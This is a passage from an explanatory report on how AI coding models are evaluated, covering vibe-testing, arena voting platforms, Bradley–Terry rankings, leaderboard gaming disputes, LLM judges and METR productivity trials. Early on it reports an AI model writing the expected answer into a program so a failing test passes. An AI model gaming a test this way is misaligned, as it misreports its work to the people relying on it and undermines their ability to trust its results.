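On personalised prompts, the students agreed with the LLM judges 50% of the time and with one another 40% of the time, the latter no better than chance by the usual measure. Only eight comparisons had personalised prompts. The answers were long, some students admitted to skimming them, and they had to judge for someone whose needs they didn't share. Itzhak and colleagues call this part of the check inconclusive and accept that the shift may partly reflect the LLM judges' own biases. People therefore broadly support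 the initial 3% figure but haven't confirmed the rise to 77%.

The experiment also leaves out much of what vibe-testers do. Each model gave one answer to a short, self-contained problem, whereas Willison and Schmidt worked with agents for hours and corrected them along the way.

### What users can notice that tests miss

Vague requests are hard to test because a test needs a definite right answer. In the Cursor interview, Sualeh Asif, another co-founder, said that real users write in half-broken English or ask the model to do what they did before. The person who wrote such a request knows what they meant and can tell at once whether the model understood. Cherny gives the example of asking Claude to make a failing test pass. Sometimes the model wrote the expected answer into the program, which was clearly not what he wanted, but no automatic check of that test could have caught this because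 the test passed.

Benchmarks can capture some of this. Cursor built its own, CursorBench, after its staff noticed that public scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new models. Epoch AI describes CursorBench's tasks as ambiguous, spread over several files, and taken from real Cursor sessions. One contains only an error report and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the model has to notice. When Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9%, Schmidt's team suspected cheating, but they read its records on the hardest tasks and found genuine solutions. Someone still has to decide what the user in each task meant, and another user may mean something different by the same words.

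How well a model suits a team's work depends on details that no general benchmark could include, such as the team's habits and the age of its code. Amp's *Opus 4.7* reports that the model is better at keeping "the shape of a change in its head" while carrying it through a project. Amp also removed two search tools it had built for earlier models because the new one was so capable with ordinary command-line tools. That decision makes sense for Amp's product, but the maker of a different agent can learn little from it.

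Most scores also leave out the effort of supervising a model. Suppose two agents both produce a program that passes the tests, but one needed a single request and the other needed four corrections and an hour of reading by the engineer. A benchmark counts both as successes. Anthropic's customer story says that with Claude Fable 5, Schmidt no longer had to remind the model of context or audit its results. Users also see how an agent goes about its work. In *joy and curiosity 64*, Thorsten Ball, an engineer at Amp, describes watching an agent work on drawing certain characters on the screen. He was more impressed by how the agent had set up screenshots to check its own results than by the finished drawing.

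Researchers could count how often users correct a model's code and time how long they take to review it. An attentive user gets a rough idea of both without any preparation, though these impressions may not be accurate.

### When two testers disagree

Two competent people can reach opposite verdicts on the same two models if they give them different work. Amp's advice on Opus 4.5 varies for this reason. It told customers who often found Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini struggling that Opus would be far more capable. It told those satisfied with Sonnet that they would pay about 35% more for the same task and would benefit only if they moved on to harder ones. Willison's weekend of use fits the second case. He found no clear difference between Sonnet and Opus, while they scored 20 points apart in Amp's internal tests, and both results could be right for the tasks involved.

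People may also agree about every quality of an answer and still disagree about which answer is better, because they weight those qualities differently. In Itzhak and colleagues' profiles, the beginner gives clarity a weight of 5, a human tone 5 and fit with their work 2, while the advanced developer gives them 3, 1 and 5. Suppose both agree that answer A is clearer and sounds more human, that answer B fits better into existing work, and that the two are otherwise equal. The beginner would prefer A by 10 points to 2, and the developer would prefer B by 5 to 4.

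In the experiment, the weights made little difference, since equal weights gave similar results. The profiles had already affected how each quality was judged, because an explanation that a beginner finds clear may strike an expert as padding.

This defence covers only claims about what suits a particular person. If one tester reports that a program handles an empty list correctly and another reports that it crashes, they can run it and find out who is right.

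## How do public platforms turn developers' votes into rankings?

A public platform collects thousands of votes from many people and uses them to calculate a score for each model. The result depends less on any one person's habits than it does when a single engineer tries two models. The best-known platform, LMArena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. Its visitors choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Platforms for code work in much the same way, but voters may see anything from a few suggested lines in an editor to a finished program.

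### A vote inside the editor

Copilot Arena is an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for editing code. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, describe how it collects votes during ordinary work:

1. While the programmer types, the extension sends the code around the cursor to two models.
2. It waits until both have finished, then shows their suggestions one above the other, in random order.
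3. The programmer presses Tab to accept the upper suggestion or Shift+Tab to accept the lower one. A programmer who wants neither keeps typing.
4. The extension records each acceptance as a vote for the model that wrote the suggestion.

The median time to choose was seven seconds, which is long enough to read a few lines but not to test them.

The extension waits for both suggestions before showing either, because faster models would otherwise have an advantage. This makes the programmer wait for the slower model, and people accept fewer suggestions when they have to wait. Chi and colleagues therefore estimated how long each pair of models would take and chose fast pairs more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Because the order of the suggestions is random, any tendency to take the upper one benefits every model equally often, although it still makes the models look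 more alike than they are.

Chat models also had trouble filling a gap in existing code, because they had been trained to write from beginning to end. Many repeated code that was already there or got the formatting wrong. Chi and colleagues told the models to begin by repeating some of the code before the gap and end by repeating some of the code after it, then deleted the repeats automatically. On gap-filling problems made from HumanEval, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%. Without this step, the votes would have reflected formatting errors more than programming ability.

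In three months, the extension served over 4.5 million suggestions from 10 models to 1,642 users and recorded 11,604 votes, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions and seven per user. Because users vote only when they accept a suggestion, the ranking measures which model they prefer in those cases, but not how often a model's suggestions are useful.

### From wins to strengths

A plain win rate would favour a model that happened to face weak opponents. Copilot Arena and Arena use the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical model that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per competitor. It gives each model i a strength β_i and assumes that i beats j with probability

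p_ij = e^(β_i) / (e^(β_i) + e^(β_j))

The probability that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their strengths, which equals ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)), the logarithm of the odds that i wins. Leaderboards choose the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. They usually multiply these strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and add a constant to put them on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, a model with a 400-point lead has 10-to-1 odds of winning.

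Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and 174 × ln 1.5 gives a lead of about 70 points. The 95% interval for the win rate runs from 50.4% to 69.6%, which corresponds to a lead of about 3 to 144 points.

Small advantages take many more votes to detect. A win rate of 52% corresponds to a lead of 14 points, and its 95% interval excludes 50% only after about 2,400 votes. With that many votes, a platform would still miss a true win rate of 52% about half the time. It would need about 4,900 votes to detect that rate four times out of five.

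The Bradley–Terry model also combines results from different pairs. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 2.25, so A should beat C 69% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly. This works only if preferences are consistent. If voters do compare A and C, and A wins only 60 of 100 votes, no set of strengths fits all three results. The best fit puts neighbouring models 47 points apart, which implies that A beats B 57% of the time and C 63% of the time. The order is right, but every predicted win rate is off by about 3 percentage points.

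Copilot Arena's 10 models form 45 pairs, with an average of 258 votes per pair. Because the ranking pools votes across pairs, each model's score rests on at least 2,000 votes. Chi and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the scores by resampling the votes many times, which treats every vote as independent. One person's votes probably resemble one another, so the true confidence intervals are likely somewhat wider.

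### Little agreement with benchmarks

DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Copilot Arena's ranking, with Mistral's Codestral close behind. That ranking had a rank correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general ranking. Its correlations with three benchmarks (LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench) were between −0.15 and 0.10.

Chi and colleagues conclude that human feedback captures something that fixed benchmarks miss. The evidence is weak because ten models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The 95% interval around the measured correlation of 0.10 with benchmarks runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be about as strong as the one measured with Chatbot Arena.

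An individual model can place very differently in developers' votes and on a fixed benchmark. Willison noted that a new version of Codestral shared first place on Copilot Arena in January 2025 but scored only 11% on a benchmark from aider, a programming tool. A model may be good at finishing a line quickly but unable to carry out a larger change.

Chi and colleagues also looked at whether the kind of work affected which model people preferred. They split the votes in four ways and counted the pairs of models whose win rate differed by more than 16.6 percentage points between the two groups:

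| Comparison | Pairs with a large difference |
|---|---|
| Front-end and back-end work, or algorithm problems | 14 of 45 |
| Long or short surrounding code | 8 of 45 |
| Filling a gap, or only continuing the code | 7 of 45 |
| Other programming languages, or Python | 3 of 45 |

The type of task mattered most and the programming language least. Some of these differences must be due to chance. Algorithm problems made up only 18% of the data, or about 46 votes per pair if they were evenly spread, so a win rate on them has a standard error of about 7 points. Large chance differences are more common in small groups, which may explain part of why task type appeared to matter more than programming language. This explains less of the gap between task type and the length of the surrounding code, because the length groups were also small, each with a fifth of the data.

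The smaller models tended to do worse on work that differs from benchmark problems. Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, did worse on front-end and back-end tasks, long contexts and languages other than Python. Chi and colleagues suspect that such models were trained too heavily on contest-style problems. If so, a team that builds websites should give little weight to a ranking based on algorithm puzzles, but it can probably use a Python ranking even if it works in JavaScript.

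### Judging a program by running it

Long programs are hard to judge by reading, so some platforms run the code before the vote. In WebDev Arena, which LMArena launched in December 2024, a visitor might ask for a chess game. Two models each write one, and the visitor plays both before choosing. The platform accepted only single-file applications built with the web frameworks React and Next.js, so Willison, in *WebDev Arena*, called it "a React, TypeScript and Tailwind benchmark".

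Arena's analysis of the votes exposed several weaknesses. Many visitors had clicked one of the sample prompts on the start page. Removing repeated prompts cut the votes from 103,096 to 61,473, though the ranking hardly changed. In 18% of votes, people rated both applications as bad, often because the code didn't run. Ratings also depended partly on how well a model handled the fixed format in which the platform required code. The models Arena tested without this requirement scored 13 to 89 points higher, with Gemini gaining the most.

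BigCodeArena (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of programming, with ten languages and eight environments for running code. It shows both programs only when both have finished running, so speed can't influence the vote. Users can then try out each program and edit its code. The platform collected 14,123 conversations in five months. The ranking used only the 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had run.

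OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest in BigCodeArena, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In WebDev Arena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was second and o3-mini was not in the top three. Both platforms ran the code, so the difference in rankings probably comes from their users and tasks.

*Evaluating and Aligning CodeLLMs on Human Preference* (2024) introduced CodeArena, a set of 397 prompts based on users' requests. Despite its name, CodeArena has no public voting. Every model answers the same prompts, and an LLM judge compares each answer with a reference model's. This makes results easy to repeat, and a new model can have a score within hours. But model developers can train on published prompts, and the score reflects an LLM's preferences, which may differ from people's. Live platforms receive new requests every day, but no two models answer quite the same set.

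| Platform | What is compared | Requests | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Arena | Suggestions in an editor | Users' own work | 11,604 |
| WebDev Arena | Running web applications | Visitors' requests | 103,096, including repeats |
| BigCodeArena | Code and its results | Visitors' requests | 4,731 |
| Code Arena | Web applications built by agents | Visitors' requests | 391,241 by June 2026 |
| CodeArena | Written answers | 397 fixed prompts | None (LLM judge) |

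Code Arena (two words) replaced WebDev Arena in November 2025. Models there work as agents that create and edit files over many steps. Arena started a new leaderboard because people had voted under different conditions in WebDev Arena.

On LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* for 9 January 2026, one model with 1,647 votes had a score of 1481, give or take 17 points, and its rank could have been anywhere from second to fifth. Another model, with 11,612 votes, had a margin of error of 8 points. By June, Arena listed 90 models. Claude Fable 5 had 1654 points, and GLM-5.2, an open model at less than a tenth of the price, had 1593. A 61-point lead means that voters would prefer Fable to GLM about 59% of the time, so a buyer might reasonably choose the cheaper model.

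Arena has since added a leaderboard for applications with databases and logins, and in November 2026 one for 3D graphics. Its list of leaderboards that month did not include Copilot Arena. Similar voting continues in a commercial product, where Devin's *Arena Leaderboard* ranks models by the choices of people who use Cognition's coding agent. The answer they choose becomes the basis for the next step. Some scores there are very uncertain. Kimi K2.6 has 1,028 points with a margin of 65, and GPT-5.4 has 1,031 with a margin of 23.

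### Who votes, and on what

These platforms do not select voters to represent programmers in general. Copilot Arena and BigCodeArena advertised in open-source communities and offered free access to models instead of payment. For BigCodeArena, Zhuo and colleagues also recruited 15 volunteer experts and told them to hold conversations of at least two exchanges. The ranking excluded shorter conversations, so these 15 people may have cast a large share of the votes it used. Chi and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far their Copilot Arena results cover real-world use.

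Arena has responded by filtering the votes and publishing separate rankings for different tasks. Filtering can remove careless voters, but the votes still leave out the kinds of programmers who never visit the site. The separate rankings are more useful to a buyer. In May 2026 Arena sorted over 250,000 requests for web applications into seven overlapping categories. GPT-5.5 was especially strong in games and simulations, while Meta's Muse Spark did best on marketing sites and consumer products.

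Another criticism is that people vote for what looks good. Gupta, in *The Future of Live Coding Evaluations*, writes that Code Arena "largely captures the design taste of a model". Arena partly agrees, since it lists taste and aesthetics among the things voters assess, along with whether the application works and matches the request. Appearance is part of a website's quality, but a voter who tries an online shop for two minutes can see that the basket works and has little chance of noticing that the site exposes customers' addresses. Running the code helps voters notice crashes and broken buttons, but it may draw their attention away from the code.

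### Testing many versions and publishing one

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Chatbot Arena of favouring large companies. They found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. Companies could keep the results private and publish only the score of the version they released. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The evidence comes mainly from chat, but Arena's general policy on private testing makes no exception for code.

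Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to show that repeated testing gives a company an advantage. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher of two scores benefits from this noise.

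The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports two simulated gains, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions differed. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

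Arena's figure is plausible if the versions are equally good. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high on average. Gains of 50 or 100 points would require real differences between the versions. A company might train 27 versions with different styles and release the one voters like best. That version would keep its lead however many people voted, because voters do prefer it.

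Arena considers it good for companies to test multiple versions of a model on its site, because this helps them find their best one. But the version that wins the most votes may not be the most useful at work, and a company that can test 27 versions has a better chance of finding one that wins votes than a company that can test two. Arena replied that any company may test as many versions as the system can handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

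Singh and colleagues also argue that companies learn from the conversations the site shares with them. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena answered that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't show that people's votes would change as much.

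### Llama 4 and the new rules

The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on LMArena's leaderboard was not the one that the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its policies.

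Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* and its published policies record the main changes since then:

- In July 2025, Arena began to limit the number of votes from frequently repeated prompts, which removed about 10% of votes. It also gave less weight to comparisons that appear often, so that heavily sampled models would not dominate the calculation.
- In September 2025, it began to remove votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It also began to mark the score of a model tested before release as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on the public version.
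- By April 2026, a company that wanted a score published before a model's release had to confirm in writing that the tested and public versions were identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.

The last rule would exclude an entry like Meta's, but Arena's policy in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its score is final. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. New votes after release correct for luck in the private tests, but a company still benefits from having tried many styles.

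Arena has also changed the Bradley–Terry calculation itself. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons and found that users favoured the answer on the left. It added a term for this advantage to the formula, so a win on the left counts for slightly less than a win on the right. Arena announced the correction for text, images, search and documents, but didn't mention code.

For coding agents, Arena now relies less on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, scores agents partly by what users do, such as downloading finished files, asking for another attempt or expressing disapproval. Arena's *Coding Index* for 22 November covers over a million sessions and 69 models, with Claude Fable 5.2 in first place. Signals from users' actions need checking too. One of them, "steerability", originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user had corrected it,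 which gave models that made many mistakes more chances to do well and gave no credit to a model that made none. Arena changed the calculation at the end of September so that getting the work right the first time also counts.

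## How far can developers' judgements of code be trusted?

If most developers prefer one model's code, they may have recognised its quality, or its tidy layout may have misled them all. Developers who agree may also have missed the same bug, so their choices need checking against an independent measure of the code. Even developers who recognise good code may misjudge how much time a model saves them, which is often what their employers want to know.

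### Do developers choose the same code?

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, asked 18 developers to compare 309 pairs of programs. Three developers chose the program they would use from each pair, and their choices did not conflict on only 145 pairs (47%). Three people choosing at random would all agree on 25% of pairs, so the developers shared some standards, but not many. The pairs were hard to judge because a single model had written both programs in each. Developers could also skip a pair they considered a tie, which may account for some of the other 164 pairs.

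Developers seem to agree more in their ratings when they have clear instructions. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, studied how people rate short descriptions of what code does. In an older set of ratings by 226 developers, agreement on whether a description covered the right content was only about 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Crupi and colleagues told nine raters what each score from 1 to 5 meant, and agreement among them ranged from 0.56 to 0.81, depending on the quality rated and the programming language. The instructions may not explain the whole difference, because these raters all had a master's degree in computing and were rating newer descriptions.

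Experience doesn't remove disagreement either, as METR found when maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

### How well do LLM judges predict developers' choices?

Companies and researchers often use LLM judges because people's time is expensive. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 LLM judges with a method called TRACE, using about 500 recorded choices from each of three settings. The code completion choices came from Copilot Arena, and the chat choices came from programming requests on Chatbot Arena. In the third setting, code editing, users highlighted some code, asked for a change and chose between two results.

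The judges included general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, models trained specifically to judge, and reward models, which give each answer a numerical score. To detect position bias, the researchers showed each language model every pair in both orders. They also asked human annotators to judge 30 pairs per setting and compared the majority's choice with the original user's:

| Setting | Best judge, consistent verdicts only | Best judge, all pairs | Human majority, 30 pairs |
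|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 68.1% | 60.8% | 83.3% |
| Editing | 56.1% | 47.0% | 66.7% |
| Chat | 67.4% | 57.6% | 70.0% |

A different judge came first in each of the six comparisons. The best judges were 6 to 18 points above chance when the researchers left out verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. In the column for all pairs, which appears to count those verdicts as wrong, humans lead by 12 to 23 points. On editing, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same usable verdict in both orders on only about 72% of pairs.

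The human figures are very uncertain. The 66.7% for editing is 20 matches out of 30, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 81%. In chat, the human majority was less than 3 points ahead of the best judge's consistent verdicts, far too little to establish a difference. The completion figure may also be higher than it would be for ordinary votes, because Mittal and colleagues kept only cases where the user accepted the second suggestion. They wanted to avoid users who take the first without looking at the other.

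### What the judges and the users value

To find out why judges and users disagreed, Mittal and colleagues listed ten qualities for each setting, such as conciseness or error handling. Some came from a language model's descriptions of how the answers differed, and others from engineers' explanations of their own choices. GPT-5.1 then marked which answer in each pair was better on each quality. The researchers used these marks to estimate how strongly each quality influenced the choices of users and of each judge.

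In completion, judges gave more weight than users did to whether the logic matched the task, and less to whether the code was explicit and clear. In editing, they again tended to undervalue clarity, although one judge overvalued it. In chat, judges overvalued explanations of the code and undervalued details specific to the user's problem.

One completion had to count, for each day in a list of share prices, how many consecutive earlier days had a price no higher than that day's. One suggestion set the first day's answer explicitly and looped from the second day, while the other handled every day in the loop. The user chose the former, but five of the eight judges with a consistent verdict chose the latter.

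Mittal and colleagues treat such differences as failures by the judges, which is reasonable if the judges' job is to predict what users will choose. But a user who gives less weight to working logic may have overlooked a bug. The comparison also depends on GPT-5.1's marks. These were very similar when the researchers repeated the marking, but GPT-5.1 could have made the same mistakes each time.

LLM judges also make mistakes on questions that have a right answer. Crupi and colleagues asked eight models whether 2,686 Java and Python functions did what their descriptions required. The judges saw only the description and the code, as a reviewer would when no reference solution exists. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the functions that failed their tests. GPT-4-turbo is an old model, and current ones may do much better.

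Models and human raters can agree well on narrower tasks. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025), two researchers rated 100 code review comments and settled their differences by discussion. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings matched theirs perfectly on whether a comment was civil. Agreement was 0.85 on relevance and 0.64 on clarity, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance.

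### Do developers choose the better program?

Liu and colleagues also gave their developers pairs of programs in which one was known to be better in one respect. In 660 pairs, one program was correct and the other had failed the tests of HumanEval+ or MBPP+. In 352 pairs, one program needed fewer processor instructions than the other. In 207 pairs, an automatic analyser had found a security hole in one program, and the other was a version repaired by GPT-4o.

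Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, for a total of 23.4 minutes. Even so, between 15.1% and 40.3% of the pairs remained unsolved, depending on the quality being judged. Guessing would leave about half unsolved. The developers did better on correctness than on speed or security, and on correctness they also tended to beat the LLM judges.

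A voter on a public platform decides alone, and one person is less accurate than a majority of three. If each developer is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. For the majority to be right 84.9% of the time, p must be about 0.76. On the hardest kind of pair, where the majority was right 59.7% of the time, p is about 0.57, so a single developer would do little better than chance. If the developers tended to make the same mistakes, voting helped them less and p would be somewhat higher in both cases.

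The developers did not recognise how often they were wrong. They could rate their confidence as low, high or very high, and none of them ever chose low, even on security. They were most confident about correctness, partly because they could check it by running the code. Efficiency and security are harder to assess without specialist knowledge.

All this took minutes per pair, whereas the median choice on Copilot Arena took seven seconds. Letting voters run the code, as Zhuo and colleagues did, should help them judge whether it is correct, but it helps less with faults that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

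### Faults that appear after the choice

Suppose two programs look up a customer by name in a database. One pastes the name into the text of a database command, and the other passes it separately as data. Both find the right record for "Alice", so a voter who tries a few names sees no difference. But an attacker can type a name that contains part of a command, which the first program will run.

Collecting more votes does little to correct for rare bugs. If a bug appears in one use out of a thousand, a voter who tries ten inputs has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the faulty program would otherwise win 52% of votes, it would still win about 51.5% even if everyone who saw the bug switched to the other program. More votes would make the estimate of that share more precise, but would not increase the bug's effect on it.

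Developers can also miss how hard code will be to maintain, because the difficulty appears later, when somebody has to change the code, and that is often a different person. If a developer accepts a long, repetitive function that works today, a colleague may later have to correct the same mistake in four places.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare companies that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all. After adopting coding agents, companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The number of completed work items, such as bug fixes and features put into use, did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

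Much of the extra work seems to have been delayed in review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Somebody tracking only how much code developers accept would have missed these delays and revisions. The study doesn't compare models, though, and none of these studies follows preferred and rejected code for long enough to count security holes or repairs years later.

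### Did the preferred models save time?

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen et al., 2024) tested whether benchmark scores or users' preferences predict how fast people work. In the experiment, 243 programmers, mostly students, had 35 minutes to solve short programming tasks. Each worked without AI or with one of seven models, which suggested code in the editor or answered questions in a chat window. The models are now obsolete, but few other experiments have measured preference and speed in the same people.

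With the editor and chat versions combined for time and helpfulness, three of the model types compared as follows:

| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied | Rated helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

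People without AI needed about 400 seconds per task, so the two better models saved a substantial share of the time, though only GPT-3.5's saving was statistically significant. Users liked CodeLlama 34B least, although they worked faster with it than with the 7B version. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be chance, but anyone choosing between them by acceptance rate or rated helpfulness would have picked the 7B version, which saved no time.

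Another measure of users' behaviour, whether they kept the suggestions they accepted, agreed better with the times. Mozannar and colleagues checked the program 15, 30 and 60 seconds after each acceptance and found that suggestions from CodeLlama 34B and GPT-3.5 remained more often than those from CodeLlama 7B. Acceptance alone can be misleading because programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it.

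Benchmark scores predicted the direction of the gains but not their size. In chat, CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher on HumanEval than the 7B version, in relative terms, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster (95% interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster). GPT-4o's users were not significantly faster than GPT-3.5's. The tasks were short, so a better model may have had little room to save more time.

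The effect of AI help also depended on the kind of work. It cut the time for data-handling tasks by about 26%, but people with AI took about 11% longer on algorithm problems taken from HumanEval.

### Explanations, delays and names

Users disliked CodeLlama 34B partly for reasons that had little to do with whether its code worked. In the chat version, it took about ten seconds to answer, twice as long as CodeLlama 7B or GPT-3.5, and its users complained about delays more often. Mozannar and colleagues found no significant effect of this delay on how well people performed. In the editor, 54% of its users' comments mentioned suggestions that ignored the context, compared with about 30% for the other two models.

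People don't necessarily prefer longer explanations. Users in the RealHumanEval study asked for chat answers with less text, and one wanted the assistant to "get rid of all explanations and stick to code only". This fits the TRACE result that chat users care less about explanations than LLM judges do. Clear presentation in chat also influenced GPT-4o's verdicts significantly more than people's. Beginners may differ, as the invented beginner in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment did.

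Comments inside the code may be more misleading. Liu and colleagues removed them from most of their pairs because comments written by a model can make faulty code "sound right". They found that comments could worsen the choices of LLM judges, but did not test this on people. In the TRACE data, however, people who asked for edits gave more weight to clear documentation and explicit names than most LLM judges did, so a well-commented wrong answer might appeal to them too.

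These studies don't show how much a well-known model name influences programmers. The public platforms hide names until after the vote, so their data can't reveal the effect. But people who try models informally nearly always know which one they are using, and if they expect it to be good, they may keep thinking so despite evidence against it. Something similar happened to developers in METR's best-known experiment.

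### Feeling faster and working slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

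The developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the trial they thought it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers predicted fairly well how long individual tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made. This is hard to learn from experience because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. People who compare two models on different days have the same problem.

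Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Working with AI may feel faster because it takes less effort, though Becker and colleagues found only unclear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

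The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the study only just establishes that there was a slowdown. These developers also knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to contribute, and Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is more striking, at about 39 percentage points, but both results come from only 16 people.

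### Does the result hold for newer tools?

The slowdown METR found in its first experiment probably no longer holds. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

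METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants left out some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people unwilling to take part. In addition, developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

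Developers now report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. They gave lower figures for how much more valuable their work had become, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. This may be because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive chart that adds little to a project.

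METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the sample may contain unusually enthusiastic users.

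METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that compared developers' estimates of their speed with recorded times for the same people on the same measure. No newer experiment has repeated the comparison. Developers may still overestimate their speed by a wide margin, even if AI now makes them faster.

Other evidence also points to real gains. Epoch AI examined the public repository for OpenAI's programming tool Codex and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided. But three AI models estimated those times, so this evidence also depends on LLM judges.

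METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a design better suited to comparing models. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so participants had less reason to refuse. But the pilot covered only one task, and a faster script may still be hard to maintain.

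### When preference is the right measure

A company choosing the default model for its code editor may mainly want to know which one developers will be happy to use. Developers' choices are direct evidence of that, and a test of correctness can't replace them. It can also be reasonable to prefer a slower tool. Some developers in METR's trial found working with AI less tiring, and many kept using Cursor. A developer may be better off finishing an hour later if they still have energy for the evening.

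The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. Nobody had to pay, and METR considers the answers weak evidence. An employer might also value the tools differently, since it pays for any extra hour of work and doesn't share the benefits a developer enjoys after work.

Developers' judgements of quality are more trustworthy when the standard is clear and they have time to apply it. Crupi and colleagues' raters agreed most closely, at 0.81, on whether a description of Java code covered what the code does, which they could check by reading the code. Liu and colleagues' developers, who spent several minutes on each pair, judged correctness better than the LLM judges did. For security, adding an automatic analyser would help a team more than collecting more votes.

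## What goes wrong when an evaluation is informal or unpublished, and what repairs it?

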